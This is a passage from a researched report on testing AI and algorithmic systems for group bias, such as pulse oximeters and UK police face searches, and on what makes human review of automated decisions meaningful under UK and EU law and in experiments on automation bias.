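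Comparing two groups takes even more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 8% and 5%, the provider needs roughly 1,050 people in each group. A test with 200 people per group will usually miss a gap of that size, and the provider may then truthfully report that it found no significant difference.

### Pulse oximeters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test pulse oximeters on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The root mean square error, a measure of accuracy, had to be no more than 3 points. To calculate it, testers square the errors, average them and take the square root. Suppose a device is off by 1 point for eight light-skinned participants and by 5 points for two dark-skinned ones. Its root mean square error is √((8 × 1² + 2 ×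 5²) / 10), or about 2.4, so it passes. Including two dark-skinned participants did little to protect dark-skinned patients, because the test combined those participants' errors with everyone else's instead of showing them separately.

In a 2020 study of hospital patients, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests. When the oximeter showed a reassuring oxygen saturation of 92–96%, the blood test showed less than 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. A doctor relying on the device would be about three times as likely to miss dangerously low oxygen in a Black patient as in a white patient. The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

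The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) would change the test considerably by recommending at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, according to MedTech Dive. That is at least 38 people per group, far fewer than 456, but estimating the average error of a continuous reading takes fewer people than estimating how often a rare mistake occurs.

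In April 2026 the FDA still marked the draft "Not for implementation", and even a final version would contain only non-binding recommendations. The draft also largely leaves out over-the-counter oximeters, according to Undark (2025). Experience with the 2013 guidance suggests that manufacturers may not follow a recommendation. In a study reported by Sleep Review, only 25% of the summaries that the FDA has published since 2016 when clearing devices contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A manufacturer might have tested on dark skin without mentioning it, but a hospital couldn't tell from the summary.

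Many pulse oximeters might pass a stricter test. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* describes a laboratory comparison of 34 oximeters on healthy adults, at least a quarter of whom had dark skin. Of the 34 oximeters, 28 met the 2017 international standard, and 21 met the expected new standard, which also limits the difference in performance between skin tones. A hospital with these results could buy one of the 21.

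### Setting a threshold for police face searches

UK police compare pictures of unknown suspects, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how similar each stored face is to the picture and returns the faces that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it return more wrong matches but miss fewer correct ones.

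The Home Office commissioned a test of this software, made by the company Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers ran pictures of 401 actors, extras and police cadets against about 180,000 photographs, balanced by ethnicity and sex. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, and there was practically no difference between groups. The trouble appeared when the person in the picture was not in the database and the software should have returned nobody:

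| Threshold | Right person found: Asian | Black | White | Wrong person returned: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the groups have nearly equal hit rates but very unequal false positive rates. At 0.9 there are no false positives, but the software finds Black suspects less often than Asian or white ones. A false positive harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, because police may treat them as a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person police were searching for.

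The 5.5% rate for Black people at 0.8 is itself a misleading average, because the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The *Gender Shades* audit found a similar kind of gap in commercial face-analysis software in 2018. The test included only 60 Black women, and with a standard error of 2.6 points, their true rate could be anywhere between about 5% and 15%. Each woman appeared in several pictures, but these were not independent tests, because a face that resembles someone in the database tends to do so in every picture. If the searches were spread evenly, nearly 600 were for Black women, but they provided only as much information as about 130 independent searches.

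The National Physical Laboratory also points out that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Black people are 4% of the population of England and Wales and nearly 10% of the arrests the laboratory used to model police searches. Its estimates for a threshold of 0.7 suggest that they would make up roughly 25% of the people the software wrongly returned as the best match. Fixing the algorithm would remove only part of that disparity, because Black people are already overrepresented in the searches.

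### What the police and the Home Office did

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a potential match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision within about a month because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.

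The loss to investigations may be smaller than it seems, because the figures do not include how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the hit rate by only about 7 percentage points. Either many of the lost leads pointed to the wrong person, or blurred CCTV pictures give even correct matches a low score. The police would need to know what became of the leads to tell which explanation is right. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that inspectors later found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much the searches contributed to investigations.

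The police and the Home Office have refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's figures, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences in false positives are large. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not been told of the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing.

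In response to the test, the Home Office bought a new algorithm from Idemia and asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office said it was confident that trained officers protect the public from the bias by checking every match. The inspectorate's findings of November 2026 weaken that claim, because some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match (*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*). The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update.

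The campaign group Big Brother Watch complains that forces were still using the old algorithm more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government plans to make a new algorithm available in 2027 and to require independent evidence that such systems do not discriminate. Testing on different groups found the bias, and the police had a setting that largely removed it, but they used that setting only briefly.

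### Testing again in use

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, within a certain range of thresholds, the new algorithm made no errors on the same pictures for any group. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a high threshold with an overall hit rate of 95%, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. The perfect score also suggests that the test was too easy to expose the remaining weaknesses, since the pictures were mostly sharp and well posed and police often have to work with worse ones.

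Live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, can perform much worse in the field than in the laboratory. In the laboratory, the software used by Essex Police found 89% of the people it should have found, but in a field trial with paid actors at the same nominal threshold of 55, it found 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Campaigners noticed that the force had justified its planned threshold with a test of another company's product. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so the force could not use that test to determine which setting would be fair. Essex Police paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

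A deployer therefore needs to repeat the group test on its own cases, and again whenever the software, the threshold or the mix of people being assessed changes. For instance, the employer might start advertising abroad and receive recordings in accents the provider never tested.

### What group testing cannot settle

Even with perfect measurements, an organisation may have to choose between different meanings of fairness. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 younger applicants and 200 of 1,000 older ones are suitable. Using the ranking, the employer invites 75% of the suitable people in each group, and 75% of those invited from each group are suitable. Then 100 of the 600 unsuitable younger applicants get an interview, about 17%, but only 50 of the 800 unsuitable older ones, about 6%. Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect system cannot in general equalise all these rates when the groups differ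 in the proportion of members who are suitable. A test can show the employer which rates differ, but someone has to decide which difference matters most, and it is worth asking applicants.

Combined groups also quickly become too small to test reliably. If the provider splits the 200 people in the earlier example by sex and three age bands, each group has about 33 people. With a true error rate of 5%, there is an 18% chance that a group of that size shows no errors. The police test included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity and gave no separate error rates for them. Under its rules, a system also counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. Providers would do better to publish the margin of error for every group and to investigate individual complaints from groups too small to test.

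Finally, a system can be equally accurate for everyone and still be used for something an organisation should not be doing. HMICFRS found that police were still using custody photographs they should have deleted under their own retention rules. A better algorithm would identify the people in those photographs more reliably, whatever their ethnicity or sex.

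## What makes human involvement meaningful, in law and in job design

Group testing does not remove individual errors, and deployers usually rely on people to catch them, as the Home Office did when it said that trained officers check every face match. UK and EU law both try to distinguish a person who really takes part in a decision from one who only signs it. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, points out that under data protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and can also be a duty in itself. An employer whose recruiter takes a real part in every rejection may therefore still owe applicants information and a review under other rules.

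### The UK test

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The article doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires whoever applies the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling, which would include a score for an applicant's suitability. Article 22D of the same law, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count, if Parliament approves. A future government could therefore make the test stricter or looser without a new Act.

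For now, the most detailed reading comes from the data protection regulator's draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
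- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every person before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, nor does reviewing a case only after someone has challenged the result. But the ICO accepts that a human took the decision when an HR manager reviews data from an automated clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness.

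This guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to publish the final version in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

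All five criteria concern the reviewer's position and conduct rather than results, so a recruiter could meet every one and still miss four out of five wrong rankings. The test can show that a person took part in a decision, but not that their involvement reduced errors.

### SCHUFA, Uber and Ola

The EU's GDPR generally prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. The EU Court of Justice widened this prohibition in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty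 to explain how it had calculated the score, and the lender could not explain it.

By the same reasoning, a company that scores applicants for an employer could be taking the decision itself, even though a recruiter sends the rejection letters. UK courts don't have to follow the judgment, because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

The court did not say how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The rate of agreement between human and system can't settle the question, because it is simply 100% minus the override rate and has the same weakness. In the hiring example, the reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors still agrees with the system in 96% of cases. Near-total agreement is a reason to examine how the reviewer reached those decisions, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer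 deferred to the score.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether humans had been meaningfully involved in Uber's dismissal of several drivers. Uber had dismissed them after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that employees in a specialist team had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal court found that human involvement in the dismissals was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its employees contributed. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also treated the calculation of a fraud probability score as automated decision-making. A deployer may therefore have to prove what its reviewers did, and job titles or an organisation chart will not be enough.

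In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million because software had suspended or blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings with no person involved, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). The case did not test nominal review, because no one reviewed the decisions. Uber is appealing. It says it ended these practices by 2022 and that its current policies include human review, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The 2023 ruling would raise the question of whether that review is meaningful.

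Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs how the provider builds human oversight into a high-risk system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An amending law postponed these duties to December 2027 for hiring systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A system that ranks job applicants could fully satisfy Article 14, with a prominent override button and clear warnings, even if the recruiter using it rejects people after a glance. The recruiter's review would still fail the data protection test, because that test applies to the individual decision.

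### What employers told the UK regulator

The best recent evidence on how employers apply the UK test comes from recruitment. For *Recruitment rewired*, published alongside the draft guidance, the ICO spoke to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions, and so owed applicants safeguards they had not put in place.

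The employers argued that hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows why this was not enough. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. The same manager using the same software can therefore be meaningfully involved in the decision about one candidate but not another, and the candidates marked red get no meaningful review, though they most need someone to notice a mistake.

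The employers volunteered for this work, which was not an audit or investigation. The ICO's *Key findings* explains that the work covered organisational processes, not outcomes, and describes no actual cases of harm. The report also doesn't give the number of employers that had the problem, so nobody can calculate a national rate from it. If anything, I would expect volunteers to be more careful than average, since an employer that suspects it is breaking the law has little reason to invite the regulator in.

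Companies describe their own oversight much more favourably. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The same document suggests that few businesses report automated decision-making because many systems keep a human involved. The recruitment findings weaken that explanation, because those employers also believed that a human was involved.

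The ICO lets employers either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or accept that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards. If the employer with 10,000 applicants rejects 9,000, reading each rejected application for three minutes would take 450 hours, which is much of the time the software was supposed to save. Many employers may do better to admit that the rejections are automated and put their effort into the safeguards. An applicant who knows that software rejected them and can get a person to look again may be better protected than one whose file a recruiter opened for five seconds.

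### Five conditions a deployer can check

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Together with the ICO's criteria and the problems it found, these give an employer five conditions to check in the reviewer's job: authority, competence, time, independent evidence and no penalty for disagreeing.

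An employer can check a recruiter's authority by following one override from start to finish. If accepting the ranking takes one click but changing it takes a written justification and a manager's approval, the recruiter has formal authority but a strong reason not to use it. Sometimes the people involved have no authority at all. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS.

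Competence means understanding both the software and the work itself. A recruiter may understand the ranking's limits but be unable to tell a good structural engineer from a mediocre one. Training records are weak evidence of competence, since the manager in the ICO's case study had been told to review every score. A more informative test is to give reviewers real files and see whether they can explain what is wrong in them.

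The ICO's five criteria, which it calls non-exhaustive, do not include time, but a lack of time explains much of what the ICO found. A manager who has an hour for 200 red candidates has 18 seconds for each. The employer can log how long reviewers keep a file open and compare this with how long it takes to read one. The time needed depends on the decision. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving may take less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

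Independent evidence means information that did not pass through the system. The ICO's draft seems too lenient on this point. In its lateness example, reviewing the clocking-in data is enough to make the HR manager's involvement meaningful. But if the clock is faulty, the data will look the same as if the employee had been late. The manager could find out only by asking the employee or checking another record, such as the door log. In the hiring case, a recruiter who sees only the score and the answers behind it can notice that the software misread an answer, but not that it never received the second page of the CV.

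Finally, reviewers must be able to override the system without being penalised. They may fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland's employment service discouraged or prohibited overrides of an algorithm that sorted job seekers, although advisers formally had the power to make them. A target for files per hour can also discourage overrides, because each one takes longer than an approval. The employer should check whether overrides count against reviewers in appraisals, and whether anyone reviews the approvals that turned out to be wrong.

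Even this last condition doesn't guarantee that reviewers will protect affected people. In a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals, described by the EDPS, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A recruiter who is free to disagree with the ranking may still share the assumptions built into it.

Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. A reviewer with unlimited time still needs the authority to change the outcome, and that authority is no use if the reviewer sees only the score. An employer that can't meet all five conditions should not describe the recruiter as a check on the system.

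### Where to put the reviewer

A reviewer can look at every case, only at cases that the system flags, at a random sample, or only at appeals. The choice affects the cost, but also how likely the reviewer is to do more good than harm. Suppose again that 500 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, half of them wrongful rejections and half wrongful invitations. Suppose also that the system flags the 1,500 applications nearest the cut-off, which contain 300 of the errors, and that 200 rejected people appeal, 25 of them with good reason. All these figures are invented for illustration:

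| Reviewer looks at | Files | Hours at 3 minutes each | Wrong outputs among them | Break-even ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every case | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 19 |
| Flagged cases | 1,500 | 75 | 300 | 4 |
| A random sample | 500 | 25 | about 25 | 19 |
| Appeals only | 200 | 10 | 25 | 7 |

The last column shows the break-even ratio from earlier, (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is now the share of wrong outputs among the files the reviewer sees. The lower the ratio, the less discerning the reviewer needs to be.

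Reviewing every case is the only arrangement that can give each person a human decision or catch errors nobody suspects. It is also the most expensive, and the reviewer spends 95% of the time on files with nothing wrong, where it is hardest to stay attentive.

Flagging sends reviewers the cases where errors are common, so even a moderately discerning reviewer can help. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should hand over cases in which, for example, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. But it also warns that a system may fail to detect cases it can't handle reliably. In the table, 200 errors are among the 8,500 applications that the system didn't flag, so even a careful reviewer won't find them. Under the ICO's draft, those 8,500 decisions would also remain solely automated.

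Reviewing a sample of files corrects very few errors directly. But a random sample of 500 shows the overall error rate to within about two percentage points, and a reviewer who sees the files together may notice a pattern. Sampling therefore supports what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, and it can lead the employer to fix the ranking for everyone. It does not count as human involvement in any individual decision, because the ICO rejects spot checks for that purpose.

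Appeals cost the least, and the applicant brings new information, such as the parental leave behind a gap, so the reviewer gets independent evidence without having to search for it. But appeals come after the harm has happened, most people with a good case may never appeal, and applicants who were wrongly given an interview have no reason to. In the table, appeals leave 225 of the 250 wrongful rejections untouched.

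For most high-volume decisions, combining these approaches makes more sense than using any one alone. The employer could review flagged cases before sending letters, check a sample of the rest to find out what the flags miss, and let everyone appeal. Cost is a poor reason to leave any case unreviewed when the decision cannot be undone, such as an arrest.

### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

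Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that they may do harm. He argues that the policies depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which research suggests they mostly can't do. If so, the policies don't provide the intended protection, but they still make it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm, because it can say that a human will catch the mistakes, then blame that person for any that are missed. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his conclusion that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

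Wilson and colleagues add that the law can encourage companies to involve a human in name only. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to claim that one did. The test in Article 22A creates a similar incentive, but it is weaker because other data protection duties still apply.

A duty to oversee at least gives someone the power to object and creates a record of whether they did. Without it, the Amsterdam court would have had no reason to ask what Uber's employees contributed, and the ICO could not have told employers that glancing at candidates marked red was not enough. A formal role also gives someone who notices a pattern of bad rankings the standing they need to raise it.

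This reply works only where both the power and the record exist. An employer that names a recruiter as reviewer but allows 18 seconds per file and keeps no notes has created what Green describes. Even when there is a record, it usually helps only after someone complains. The Uber drivers had to go to court twice, and most rejected applicants will never learn there was anything to dispute.

Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public approval before adopting the system. This would shift the burden from the reviewer to the organisation, where it belongs, because the organisation decides how much time, information and authority the reviewer gets. It would also close the main gap in the ICO's criteria, because a deployer would have to show that its reviewers catch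 errors as well as that they are in a position to. Green and defenders of oversight duties would then disagree largely about how many errors competent reviewers catch when they have the time and authority to do so, which is an empirical question.

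## How well reviewers catch wrong AI output in experiments

Experiments can show much about how well reviewers catch wrong AI output, because the experimenters know which outputs are wrong and can count how many the reviewers correct. Participants are also free to override the AI, so a lack of authority can't explain the errors they miss. But they seldom have anything at stake, and they usually see far more wrong outputs than they would with a system good enough to sell.

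### Pairs compared with the human or the AI alone

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes the largest summary of such experiments, a meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies. AI agents search for papers on people working with generative AI, read them and extract the figures, then repeat the process as new papers appear. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35).

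The measure used here, Hedges' *g*, expresses a difference in units of how much individual results vary:

***g* = *J* × (mean of the pairs − mean of the comparison group) / standard deviation**

*J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. Suppose recruiters working alone average 70 points on a test of selection decisions, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.53 means that recruiters with AI would average about 75. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average recruiter with AI would score higher than about 70% of recruiters without it. Because *g* has no unit, researchers can use it to combine results measured in correct diagnoses, essay marks and minutes saved, but they cannot convert it back into a detection rate.

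An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found much the same pattern in older technology. It pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly without generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The two meta-analyses have almost no studies in common, so their agreement adds some support for the pattern.

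The newer figures need some caution. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Small experiments reported larger gains over unaided people than big ones did, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall against the better of the two shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20, though it remains statistically significant. Part of the shortfall may also come from using the higher of two noisy scores as the benchmark, which makes the benchmark slightly too high. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular workplace.

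Much of this variation depends on whether the human or the AI is better alone. In the 2024 data, pairs beat both the human and the AI when the human was stronger (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on several tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Compared with using the AI alone, human review led to 17 fewer errors per 100 cases for birds and four more for hotel reviews.

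This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. The finding bears out Bainbridge's irony, since organisations tend to buy AI for tasks where it outperforms their staff. On those tasks, review usually made results worse than the AI's own, although the software also improved most on unaided people there (*g* = 0.74).

Reviewers can lose accuracy by distrusting a good system as well as by trusting a bad one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 92%. Nobody tested why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked the wrong questions, or rejected good suggestions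 that contradicted their first impression.

### An AI that gradually stops working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a system that used to work starts to fail, which a meta-analysis of average performance can't show. In their experiment, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

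The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In a yes/no task where the AI is always wrong, accuracy equals the detection rate, so in the last block they corrected 58% of the wrong outputs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the advice, and the accuracy of these unaided judgements did not decline, so the recordings had not become harder to judge. In the last three blocks, the unaided judgements were more accurate than those made with the AI.

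The AI worked well in the first block, where it was wrong in 10% of cases, but its reviewers ended up wrong in nearly 19%, so their involvement almost doubled the errors. The formula for errors after review gives limits for the false override rate. Participants must have changed 9.5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones if nobody caught its mistake, and about 21% if everybody did.

Most participants did not notice that the system was failing. After the experiment, 12.5% mentioned a decline without prompting, and only 37.5% reported reduced reliability when the researchers asked directly about changes. Among those who made their own diagnosis first, confidence in their diagnoses fell sooner than trust in the AI, although their diagnoses were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy may have contributed to this.

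This matters more to a deployer than the 58%, because a hospital might tolerate some missed errors for a week if its doctors reported a problem with the system, but most of these participants would have reported nothing. The hospital or the provider would have to notice such a decline through systemic oversight.

The decline was far steeper than in most real malfunctions. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so the result for that block reflects two faults. Participants could not examine a patient or see other test results, which would have helped them catch errors. A slow, fluctuating failure on a busy ward would be harder to notice than the one in the laboratory.

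### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known experiment on wrong advice dates from 2023, and its "AI" was an invention of the researchers. As Sánchez reports, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. It was always correct for the first ten images, to establish trust, and then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The last column below applies the formula for errors after review to 100 mammograms, 30 of them with a wrong suggestion:

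| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Errors left, out of 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29 |

Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, and they departed from about 18% of the right ones. At this error rate, they would barely improve on an unreviewed system, and the other two groups would make it worse.

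These percentages are weak evidence of how often radiologists miss AI errors in a clinic. The readings had no consequences for any patient, and no hospital would use software that is wrong in 30% of cases. Radiologists also disagree with one another about BI-RADS categories, so in some of the cases where they departed from a correct suggestion, they would have chosen the same category without AI. It isn't obvious whether the high error rate raised or lowered the share of errors they caught. Frequent errors give readers more reason to be suspicious, so they might catch a smaller share when errors are rare.

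Experience may protect reviewers better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. With only three readers per group, this is weak evidence that expertise can be enough to protect reviewers.

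A missing AI mark can mislead reviewers as much as a false one. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 mammograms. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. They presumably took a missing mark as a sign that the image was clear.

Wrong advice from people misleads reviewers too. Another group of researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A second human opinion is therefore also a weak check if the second person sees the first one's conclusion.

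### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the hiring example. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers trained models on the results. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

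The professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. Roughly a third worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the AI scored each characteristic, so a recruiter could see a plus next to "male" and a minus next to "female".

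The professionals followed the generic, discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality did not shrink. With the generic system, the preference for women turned into discrimination against them, and Italians also did worse.

However, even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, hardly more than chance. Most would have earned more by following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a system's recommendations, rather than automation bias. But frequent overrides do not show that reviewers have kept a system's bias out. A small push in one direction across thousands of choices still shifts the overall result, even if most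 individual recommendations have little effect.

The experiment's artificial setup probably made review harder. Reviewers saw only six characteristics for each applicant and had no independent evidence, such as a CV to read or a person to phone. They could still have discounted gender, since they could see exactly how much weight the AI gave it. In interviews afterwards, some asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

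### Doctors with a language model

A page of fluent medical reasoning is harder to disregard than a ranking or a category. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

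Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The flawed set contained errors in only three of the six cases. If scores in the other three were unaffected, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

Participants could choose whether to use the model, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Physicians given the flawed set of recommendations still ranked the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases. Quite possibly, many caught the errors or never read the recommendation, while the errors greatly reduced others' accuracy.

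### Explanations

Showing reviewers why the AI reached its conclusion, so that they can check the reasoning, is a common proposal that has had mixed results in experiments. Bansal and colleagues tested it in 2021 on tasks where people and AI were about equally accurate, and found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a 2023 study using maze puzzles, however, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the puzzle.

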